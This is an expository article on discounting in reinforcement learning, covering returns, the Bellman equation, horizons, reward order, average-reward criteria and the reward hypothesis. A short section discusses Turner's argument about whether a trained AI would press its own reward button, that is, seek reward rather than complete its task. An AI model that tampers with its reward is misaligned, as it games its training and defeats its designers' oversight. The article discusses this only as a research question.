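# Discounting and the order of rewards in reinforcement learning agents

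## Rewards, returns and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It receives a numerical reward after each step, and a long run may yield thousands of them. Training needs a single score for the whole run, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. The usual rule adds them up, often giving less weight to later ones. That weighting largely determines how far ahead the program plans and whether it gains anything by reaching rewards sooner.

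In a warehouse robot that collects parcels, the control program is the agent. The environment is everything outside the program's direct control, including the shelves, the parcels and even the robot's own motors. At each step the agent observes the state (here the robot's position, load and battery charge) and picks an action, such as driving forward, lifting a parcel or going back to recharge. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, here from the charging dock to the end of the shift, after which the robot starts afresh.

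*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, builds the theory from these parts. Its example, similar to the parcel robot, is a machine that picks up empty cans in an office. The machine earns 1 for each can and gets −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The chapter assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, and a decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. For example, if the parcel robot can empty a shelf, the state has to record which shelves are already empty.

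### From many rewards to one number

Suppose an episode lasts five steps. The robot lifts a small parcel at step three, for a reward of 1, and a large one at step five, for a reward of 3. The other steps earn no reward, so the sequence of rewards is 0, 0, 1, 0, 3. The return is a single number calculated from this sequence, and training steers the agent towards policies with a high average return.

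The undiscounted return is the sum of the rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Here it is 4, and reordering the five rewards would not change it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) scores an agent by this sum over a fixed number of steps, although it lets each reward depend on everything that happened before it.

The discounted return multiplies each reward by a further factor γ for every step of delay:

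G₀ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the small parcel counts for 0.81 and the large one for 3 × 0.6561 = 1.97, for a return of 2.78. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 the formula becomes the plain sum again. The formula came to reinforcement learning from economics. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls it the standard solution and cites work on it going back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937.

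The average reward divides the sum by the number of steps, which gives 4/5 = 0.8 for the robot's episode. It is mainly used for tasks that never end, where it is the limit of the average over longer and longer runs. Hutter compares this limit with the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes the weights add up to 1 and puts both measures on the same scale. He proves that if the average and the rescaled discounted value, counted from later and later starting points, both settle to limits, those limits are equal. Sometimes only one of them settles. With the endless sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average goes to 0.5, but the rescaled discounted value at γ = 0.9 keeps alternating between 0.526 when a 1 comes next and 0.474 when a 0 comes next.

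Returns also depend on chance. If the large parcel is on its shelf half the time, the robot's discounted return is 2.78 on some days and 0.81 on others. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, so the value of the charging dock here is about 1.79.

### The recursion

Every term of the discounted return after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out gives

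Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(rₜ₊₂ + γrₜ₊₃ + γ²rₜ₊₄ + …)

and the bracket is simply the return counted from one step later. So

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

with the return after the final step set to 0. For the five-step episode one can work backwards. G₄ is 3, G₃ is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, G₂ is 1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.43, G₁ is 3.09, and G₀ is 2.78, as before.

The Bellman equation states that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can use it to correct a value estimate after a single step. The agent could instead finish many episodes and average the returns that followed each state, but that is slow when episodes are long and impossible when they never end. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's current estimate for the small parcel's shelf is 3.0. It lifts the parcel, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state that it estimates at 2.5. The equation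 then gives 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, so the agent moves its old estimate part of the way from 3.0 towards 3.25. Over many such steps, the effect of a distant reward spreads back to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

The recursion also holds at γ = 1, but a γ below 1 makes the corrections converge. If two complete sets of estimates for the same policy differ by at most 1 in any state, they differ by at most γ after every estimate in both sets has been fully corrected once, by at most γ² after two rounds, and so on. The influence of the agent's initial estimates therefore fades. At γ = 1 the corrections alone don't guarantee this shrinkage, so convergence has to come from the task, for instance because every episode ends.

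### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the usual rough measure of the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead over which rewards still carry significant weight. Hutter uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that account for half of the total weight. The first h steps account for a fraction 1 − γʰ of the total, which reaches one half at h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

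| γ | Total weight, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | Weight of a reward 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A reward at the horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps away, still counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value, but the weight falls steeply beyond that point. Hutter says that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

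Small changes in γ can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot can choose between a parcel worth 1 now and a parcel worth 2 ten steps later. After discounting, the later parcel is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9, 1.20 at γ = 0.95 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so the robot takes the immediate parcel at γ = 0.9 and the later one at the two higher values. The break-even point is γ = 0.933. Hutter observes that every finite horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too short for chess.

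γ is easy to misread because a step has no fixed length in seconds. With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes one decision a minute gives half the total weight to rewards in the next 69 minutes. In the usual set-up for Atari video games, a long-standing test for these methods, the agent acts on every fourth frame, or about fifteen times a second, so the same γ gives half the weight to rewards in about the next five seconds.

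### Why discount at all

There are several separate reasons to set γ below 1, and they call for different values of it.

One reason to discount is that the designer wants rewards sooner. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an undiscounted agent has no incentive to be quick, because it collects the same total no matter when it reaches the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise in which a robot earns 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, and shows no improvement with training. Without discounting, every escape returns exactly 1, however long it takes. Discounting would fix this, and so would a reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze. Discounting also gives an agent a reason to delay penalties. In the chapter's pole-balancing task, a penalty of −1 for dropping the pole shrinks with delay,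 so the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can.

If the designer cares only about success, the preference for speed is a distortion, and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures it for tasks with a single reward at the end. Discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same fixed length, because it shrinks every success equally, but if an episode stops at the moment of success, early success counts for more. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time after 10 steps scores 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.54 and beats one that succeeds 80% of the time after 50 steps, which scores 0.48. The paper shows that a γ of at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the distortion below ξ in episodes of at most H steps. For ξ = 0.05 and H = 100, that means γ ≈ 0.9995, which is much closer to 1 than the usual 0.99.

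A designer with no preference about timing may still discount because the run could stop at any moment. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off for good. The chance that it is still working k steps later is 0.99ᵏ, so the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards equals the discounted sum at γ = 0.99. Its expected working life is 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, which is also the total of the discount weights. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar equivalence in a proof about agents that produce each action by gradually removing noise. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a looser version, that the outcome becomes less certain the longer the delay. The equivalence is exact only if the risk is the same at every step and the model of the environment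 does not already include it. The can-collecting robot's environment already includes the flat battery, with its own probability and penalty, so discounting for it would count the risk twice.

Endless tasks give a mathematical reason for discounting. A robot that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, and so does a robot that earns 1 at every tenth step, so the plain sum cannot rank the first robot higher. With γ = 0.9, the first robot's return is 10, the maximum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average reward also separates the two robots, at 1 and 0.1, but it ignores any finite delay. A robot that idles for its first million steps and then earns 1 at every step still has an average reward of 1. The need for a finite sum rules out γ = 1 but does not determine which smaller value to use.

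The last reason concerns training. The agent estimates values from limited experience, and the recursion carries errors in one estimate into others. If every one-step correction can be off by as much as ε, the resulting values can be off by as much as ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this greater spread of errors and adds that an agent with a long horizon is more likely to overfit, that is, to learn accidents of its data. A lower γ reduces both risks but introduces a bias, since the agent is now solving a different problem. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed that, for several learning methods that use the recursion, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that keeps the estimates from fitting the data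 too closely. How much this helped in their experiments depended strongly on the data, including the amount.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learned to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it ran. Raising γ above the default of 0.99 helped with planning over long horizons but made learning less stable, and the resulting policies generally took longer to solve the problem. This was a single artificial benchmark, so the 0.99 figure may not carry over to other tasks. Instead of keeping γ fixed, *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes starting training with a low value and raising it as learning proceeds.

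### Stating the aim and helping the training

When a task involves a preference for early reward or a real risk of the agent being switched off, γ should follow from the task. Designers may also choose γ to stabilise training, which doesn't change their objective. Both uses share a symbol and often a line of code. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* states that γ should ideally come from the task, but acknowledges that practitioners lower it for stability even when the objective is undiscounted. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) explicitly separates the two uses. It aims to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards and introduces γ only later, as an algorithm setting that reduces noise but adds some bias.

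Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows how easily researchers confuse the return an agent is trained on with the return it is evaluated on. Atari agents usually train on a discounted return, but papers report their undiscounted score per episode. He recommends that authors state both the γ used in training and the γ used in evaluation, and that they use the same evaluation γ for all the methods they compare. For Atari, the evaluation γ would normally be 1. Evaluated at γ = 1, the parcel robot that trained at γ = 0.9 and took the near parcel scores 1 where it could have scored 2. This shortfall is an error introduced by the training method. If the designer's actual objective had used γ = 0.9, taking the near parcel would have been correct. The choice of γ also matters in language-model training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted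 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a γ close enough to 1 preserves the undiscounted optimum in tasks of finite length. *ProCredit* (2026) reports shorter runs and lost accuracy on harder tasks when γ was below 1.

In endless tasks, γ arguably cannot express an aim at all. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its discounted return averaged over all the steps of a very long run. The reward at step 1,000 counts at full weight in the return that starts just before it, at weight γ in the return that starts one step earlier, at γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and the total is the same for every other reward except a few near the start. The score is therefore the average reward multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so changing γ rescales the scores of all policies alike and leaves their ranking unchanged. Castro cites a stronger claim by Naik and colleagues (2019),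 that in endless tasks discounting is incompatible with function approximation, the use of a neural network or similar model in place of a separate entry for each state. The averaging argument applies only if all moments of the run matter equally to the designer. Someone who cares about the return from one particular starting point, such as the day the robot goes into service, can still use γ to specify how strongly to favor earlier rewards.

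## When the order of rewards makes no difference

The rewards 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 in any order. A return is order-insensitive if, for every sequence of rewards r₁, …, rₙ, rearranging the rewards leaves the return unchanged. It is enough to check that swapping two neighbouring rewards never changes the return in any sequence, because a series of these swaps can produce any rearrangement.

Reordering the rewards doesn't change the undiscounted return or the average over a fixed number of steps, which is the same sum divided by a constant. It can change the discounted return for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

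### Swapping two rewards

Suppose a reward a arrives after a delay of i steps and a reward b after a longer delay of j steps, where the very next reward has a delay of 0. Between them they add aγⁱ + bγʲ to the return. If they trade places, they add bγⁱ + aγʲ instead. All the other rewards keep their weights, so the swap lowers the return by

(a − b)(γⁱ − γʲ)

and a negative result means that the return rises. At γ = 1 the second bracket is zero and the swap has no effect. For γ between 0 and 1 the second bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on which reward is larger. Postponing the larger of two unequal rewards always lowers the return, and bringing it forward always raises it.

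At γ = 0.9, the rewards 3, 2, 1 give a return of 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61, while 1, 2, 3 give 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23. The formula gives the gap directly, as (3 − 1)(1 − 0.81) = 0.38. The other four orders give returns between these two.

| Order of rewards | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 5.61 | 4.25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 5.52 | 4.00 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 5.51 | 3.75 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 5.33 | 3.25 |
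| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 5.32 | 3.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 5.23 | 2.75 |

Any sequence that is not in decreasing order has a smaller reward immediately before a larger one, and swapping those two raises the return. Decreasing order is therefore best at every γ between 0 and 1, and increasing order is worst. The same rule puts penalties last, since −1 is less than 0. A person who likes things to get better over time would put 1, 2, 3 at the top of the table, but no γ between 0 and 1 produces that ranking.

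The value of γ can still affect how the orders between the best and the worst rank. At γ = 0.9, the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 has a return of 1.66, which is lower than the 1.71 for 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. At γ = 0.5, the first sequence has the higher return, 1.06 compared with 0.75. Neither sequence ever has a higher return than 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

For two neighbouring rewards, the formula becomes (a − b)γⁱ(1 − γ), which is often small. Swapping a 3 with the 1 that follows it at the start of an episode lowers the return by 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Fifty steps later, the same swap at γ = 0.9 lowers the return measured from the start by about 0.001.

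An agent will prefer larger rewards first as long as the weights fall with delay. Hutter studies general sequences of weights, requiring only that they never increase and have a finite total. One of his examples gives the k-th reward the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. With these weights, the rewards 3, 2, 1 score 1.92 and 1, 2, 3 score 1.08. The argument also requires that delay alone determines the weight. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a constant rate per time step as part of the common model behind almost all analysis in the field. If the rate varied with the state instead, a reward's weight would depend on the states the agent had passed through, and reordering events could change the weights as well as the rewards.

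### Rewards and events

The statement that order makes no difference can express three separate claims: that the return doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, that the return adds up the rewards without any interaction between them, or that the agent ignores the order of events.

In an additive return, each reward contributes its size times a weight, whatever the other rewards are. The discounted return is additive, since raising the first reward by 1 always raises the return by 1, but reordering the rewards can change it. The minimum of the rewards is the same in any order, but it is not additive, because raising the first reward by 1 lifts the minimum of 1, 2, 3 from 1 to 2 but leaves the minimum of 1, 1, 3 at 1. The undiscounted sum is both additive and order-insensitive.

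An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards may still need to act in a particular order, because the order of its actions can change which rewards it receives. Suppose the parcel robot loads a heavy box and a box of glasses onto its cart, drives to the dock and unloads them, and earns 1 for each box that arrives intact. If it loads the heavy box first, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and its return is 2, as it would be if the same rewards came in any other order. If it loads the glasses first, the heavy box crushes them, so its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and its return is 1. The best policy loads the heavy box first. The first step can affect the last reward because the state includes which box is at the bottom of the cart.

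Order-insensitivity affects behaviour when an agent can collect the same rewards in more than one order. Suppose the robot has one small parcel to deliver, for a reward of 1, and one large one, for a reward of 3, and can deliver them on successive steps in either order. The undiscounted return is 4 either way. At γ = 0.9, the return is 3.9 if the large parcel goes first and 3.7 if the small one does. Now suppose the small parcel holds medicine and the designer wants it delivered first. The designer has to change the rewards, because the robot has no reason to prefer either order without discounting, and discounting favours delivering the large parcel first.

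*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal way to describe this mismatch. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states and actions. Under the paper's definition, a reward function and a γ together rank trajectory A at least as high as trajectory B exactly when A's return is at least as high as B's. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking uses the expected return. In the paper's example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of the safe drive with a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked.

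A coefficient measures how well a ranking by return matches a person's own, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A tie in only one of the two rankings lowers the score. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot prefers both deliveries to none, and medicine first to medicine second. At γ = 1, the return matches the first preference and ties on the second, which gives a coefficient of 1/√2, or about 0.71. At γ = 0.9, it matches the first but reverses the second, and the coefficient is 0. A return that ranks the two delivery orders equally therefore scores higher than one that ranks them the wrong way round.

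### Finite stretches and the average reward

In endless tasks, changing the order or values of any finite stretch of rewards has no effect on the long-run average. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the first m are replaced with other values in that range. The sum over n steps changes by at most m, so the average changes by at most m/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Replacing the first thousand rewards can shift the average over 10,000 steps by up to 0.1, and the average over a million steps by up to 0.001. Larger rewards change only the bound, so even a single penalty of −1,000 doesn't affect the long-run average, provided the robot afterwards earns as much as it would have done anyway.

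Rearranging finitely many rewards is a special case, so it too leaves the long-run average unchanged, but rearranging infinitely many can change it. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 0.5. If the same ones and zeros are reordered as a single 1, then two zeros, four ones, eight zeros and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter uses this second sequence as an example of an average that never settles.

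Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the same limitation in terms of states. A state is transient under a policy if the agent eventually stops returning to it, and recurrent if the agent keeps returning to it forever. Rewards received in transient states do not affect the average reward. In their three-state example, two policies each collect an undiscounted return of 2 and then stay forever in a state that gives no reward. Both policies have an average reward of 0, but one of them is optimal at every discount factor below 1.

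The average-reward criterion ranks the reward sequences 2, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, … equally, although their discounted returns are 2 and 1 + γ, which puts the first ahead by 1 − γ. In 1969, the mathematician Arthur Veinott introduced a family of finer criteria that can distinguish them. A policy is n-discount optimal if, against every other policy and from every state, its lead in discounted value divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. The average-reward criterion is the case n = −1. For these two sequences, the quotient is (1 − γ)² at n = −1 and 1 − γ at n = 0. Both go to zero, so both policies are optimal in those cases. At n = 1 the quotient is 1, so only the policy that receives 2 immediately is optimal.

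By the swap formula, this happens for any two rewards. As γ approaches 1, the loss (a − b)(γⁱ − γʲ) goes to zero, but the loss divided by 1 − γ goes to (a − b)(j − i), the difference in size times the difference in delay. The order of a finite set of rewards therefore doesn't affect the comparison at n = 0 but can decide it at n = 1. For 3, 2, 1 compared with 1, 2, 3, the limit is 2 × 2 = 4.

Setting γ slightly below 1 differs in principle from setting it to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher note that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. If several policies tie on the undiscounted sum in a task that ends, the timing of their rewards determines which are Blackwell-optimal. In practice, the difference due to timing may be too small to calculate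 reliably. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that with γ very close to 1 and limited numerical precision, a program may find only a policy that is best by less selective criteria.

### Averaging discounted values over the states visited

A policy has a separate discounted value for each state, and it may do better than another policy from some states and worse from others. Scoring a whole policy with one number therefore requires a weight for each state. In an endless task, one option is to weight each state s by d(s), the fraction of steps that the policy spends there in the long run. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with these weights, γ does not affect the ranking of policies. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the result to a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues and to Sutton and Barto's textbook.

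Write r(s) for the expected next reward in state s, v(s) for its discounted value and P(s, s′) for the probability that s′ comes next, all under the policy in question. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′) v(s′)

Let J be the average of v(s) with the weights d(s). Taking this average on both sides gives

J = Σₛ d(s) r(s) + γ Σₛ′ [Σₛ d(s) P(s, s′)] v(s′)

The first sum is the average reward, r̄. The bracket is the fraction of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. In the long run this equals the fraction of time it spends in s′, which is d(s′). The second term is therefore γJ, so J = r̄ + γJ, and

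J = r̄/(1 − γ)

This is the same factor that came from summing the discount weights over a long run, so for every γ, even γ = 0, J ranks policies by their average reward.

This seems to conflict with the fact that a low γ makes agents short-sighted. Naik and colleagues address this with an example in which the agent makes only one decision. Going left brings a reward of 1 immediately, and going right brings a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the fork, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 on the left and 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 on the right. The average reward per step is 0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right. At γ = 0.8, the values along each route are as follows.

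| Position | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| After 1 step | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| After 2 steps | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| After 3 steps | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| After 4 steps | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| Average over the route | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The two averages are 0.2/(1 − 0.8) and 0.4/(1 − 0.8), which matches the formula. But at the fork, the only place where the agent has a choice, left has the higher value. Common algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state and prefers the action with the highest estimate, would go left. They would switch to right once γ exceeded 0.841, where 2γ⁴ = 1. So γ affects what a standard algorithm learns even though it doesn't change which direction has the higher average. Naik and colleagues accept this and say that the discount factor changes the problem for such algorithms.

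The averaging result depends on several conditions. The fractions d(s) must exist and must not depend on where the agent starts. This fails if an early mistake can trap a robot in one part of the building for good. Hutter objects to such assumptions in general, giving the loss of an arm as an example of something irreversible. Each policy's score must also weight states by how often that policy visits them. If all the weight is on the fork instead, left wins at γ = 0.8. The discounting need not be geometric, but it must depend only on delay, and the discount weights must have a finite total, which replaces the factor 1/(1 − γ). Hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + k) after k steps, doesn't qualify because its weights add up to infinity.

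Naik and colleagues use the result to argue that discounting doesn't define a proper objective for endless tasks. An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state, but it may not exist with function approximation. For example, if the robot's camera cannot tell two corridors apart, the robot has to turn the same way in both. If turning left is better in the first corridor and turning right is better in the second, neither policy is best everywhere. To choose between them, the designer has to weight the states. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it ranks policies by average reward, and so does letting γ approach 1. The remaining standard choice is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject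 this because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a very long run, and the agent may never see those starting states again.

That last step is the weakest, because start-state weights give a well-defined objective. Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, in this form. They note that the resulting policy may not be best from other starting states, but that need not matter for a robot that always starts its shift at the charging dock. The claim that discounting is not an optimisation problem therefore holds only for the state-by-state definition. With start-state weights, the remaining question is whether the objective is relevant to the task.

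Average reward also has a drawback, since it is the same for policies that differ only in transient states. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this matters for tasks with an end. Theorists often model such a task as endless by adding a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever, so every policy has an average reward of 0. To fix this, Dewanto and Gallagher add a reset step that sends the agent back to the start. But the average then depends on the length of an episode as well as its total reward. With the reset step, a policy that earns 4 in five steps averages 4/6 = 0.67, and one that earns 5 in nine steps averages 0.5, although its undiscounted return is higher. The order of rewards within an episode still has no effect on the average.

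An agent with a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold takes rewards in transient states into account. That threshold is 0.841 in the example with the fork. It was about 0.83 in a small navigation task of Dewanto and Gallagher, where Q-learning settled on worse policies with lower values and learned more slowly with higher ones. Both papers acknowledge that the threshold depends on details of the environment that the agent doesn't know in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher found that it varied with the number of states and the size of the rewards even within one family of tasks. Setting γ very high to be sure of exceeding the threshold would bring back the problem of unstable training.

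### The objective and the trained agent

An agent trained on a return that ignores order may still develop a strong preference for one order. Suppose the robot with the small and large parcels, with rewards of 1 and 3 and no discounting, learns by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. After each episode, REINFORCE makes the actions the robot took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Both orders give a return of 4, and the robot is initially equally likely to choose either. If a single parameter controls the choice through the standard logistic function and the step size is 0.1, delivering the large parcel first in the first episode raises the probability of doing so again from 50% to 55%. Delivering the small one first would lower that probability to 45%.

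The expected change in the probability is zero because both orders return the same amount, but individual updates still move it randomly, so two identical robots can develop opposite habits. Many implementations first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return. With a baseline of exactly 4, neither order changes the probability, so the robot keeps its initial preference. In both cases, the objective doesn't determine the order, so the robot's habit comes from chance or its initial settings.

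*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues more broadly that training an agent with reward need not make it represent or want reward. A later note limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without learning a model of the environment. In these methods, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations behind an action. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

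The main example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The updates strengthen whatever led it to recognise and pick up rubbish. Turner argues that even if the AI later works out that the button causes these updates, it has no particular reason to press the button itself, because training has never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button. He answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. On this view, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

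The argument implies that an agent trained on a sum of rewards doesn't have to adopt indifference to their order as a goal, nor does one trained on a discounted sum have to adopt a preference for earlier rewards. It may just have learned to deliver the large parcel first, and may keep doing so after the rewards change. The essay supports this with reasoning and analogies rather than experiments. Turner allows that training on a broad mix of tasks might reinforce reward-seeking, since reward is what the tasks have in common. The essay also doesn't analyse agents built from pretrained language models.

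The optimality theorems support the opposite conclusion. Value iteration, which uses a known model of the environment, repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values converge. The resulting policy maximises the discounted return, even if that depends on a distant reward that the agent was unlikely to find on its own. Q-learning has a similar guarantee without a model, if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. At the fork, such an agent will go left at γ = 0.8 and right at γ = 0.85, whatever habits it began with. In Dewanto and Gallagher's navigation experiments, learned policies changed with γ in this way. Turner accepts the theorems but denies that their conditions hold for capable agents in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

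Some readers thought Turner's essay overstated how common the mistake was. *I think fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect*, a reply, predicts that most reinforcement learning researchers would give broadly sensible answers if asked separately about a trained policy's own target. Another commenter agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but pointed out that training typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward.

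The two sides are largely answering different questions. The theorems describe how an agent behaves after exhaustive experience, but they don't describe what it wants. Turner is concerned with what an agent wants after limited experience, and how it would act in situations that training didn't cover. Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that the agent reaches one of the optimal policies. At γ = 1 both delivery orders are optimal, so a robot that always delivers the large parcel first is as consistent with the theorems as one that alternates.

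With discounting, the theorems determine which order is best, but the agent may need a great deal of experience to find it. At γ = 0.99, the two delivery orders return 3.99 and 3.97. If other events in the episode give the return a standard deviation of 1, an agent that compares average returns would need about 20,000 episodes of each order before the difference of 0.02 reached twice its standard error. A method that learns the value of each step separately could need far fewer, since it can leave out much of the unrelated variation. An agent that stops training earlier may well show a consistent order, but that order would be poor evidence of which γ its designer used.

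## The assumptions behind the discounted sum

Richard Sutton suggested in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. If it held without conditions, a designer could always find rewards to match a goal such as delivering the medicine first or alternating deliveries between two customers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions, four about risk and one about time.

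In this treatment, a goal is a ranking of possible histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. Since outcomes are uncertain, the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which yield one of several histories with known probabilities. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if the designer ranks its lottery over histories at least as high for all run lengths beyond some point. This definition also covers endless tasks, because the undiscounted sum of a policy with a higher average reward eventually becomes higher and stays higher.

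### Preferences over lotteries

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, so a designer with no view on how to weigh safety against speed doesn't meet this condition. Transitivity means that a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. This rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

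Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. A designer can violate independence by setting a limit on an average. Suppose the parcel robot should deliver as many parcels as possible with no more than one breakage per shift on average. Plan A delivers 10 parcels and breaks 1, while plan B delivers 14 and breaks 2, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. Plan C delivers 4 and breaks none. If a coin flip replaces each plan with C half the time, the mixture with A averages 7 parcels and 0.5 breakages, and the mixture with B averages 9 parcels and 1 breakage. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about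 constrained tasks in general.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked A, B, C from best to worst, there is some probability p at which the designer is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Let A be a shift with 10 deliveries, B a shift with 5, and C a shift with 10 deliveries and an injured worker. A designer who puts avoiding injuries before everything else prefers A to B, but prefers B to any lottery with even a tiny risk of injury, so no such p exists.

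The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference meets these four conditions exactly when some function u assigns a number, called a utility, to every history and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The preference determines u except for its zero point and unit. But u gives one number for a whole history, and the four conditions don't connect that number to rewards for single steps. Two histories that contain the same steps in different orders can have any two utilities.

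### The condition on time

Temporal γ-indifference supplies the connection. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history in it. Informally, placing t in front of both A and B has to multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Preferences don't contain differences directly, so the formal condition uses lotteries. The designer has to be indifferent between these two:

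- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Indifference means equal average utilities. Multiplying both averages by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and therefore

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

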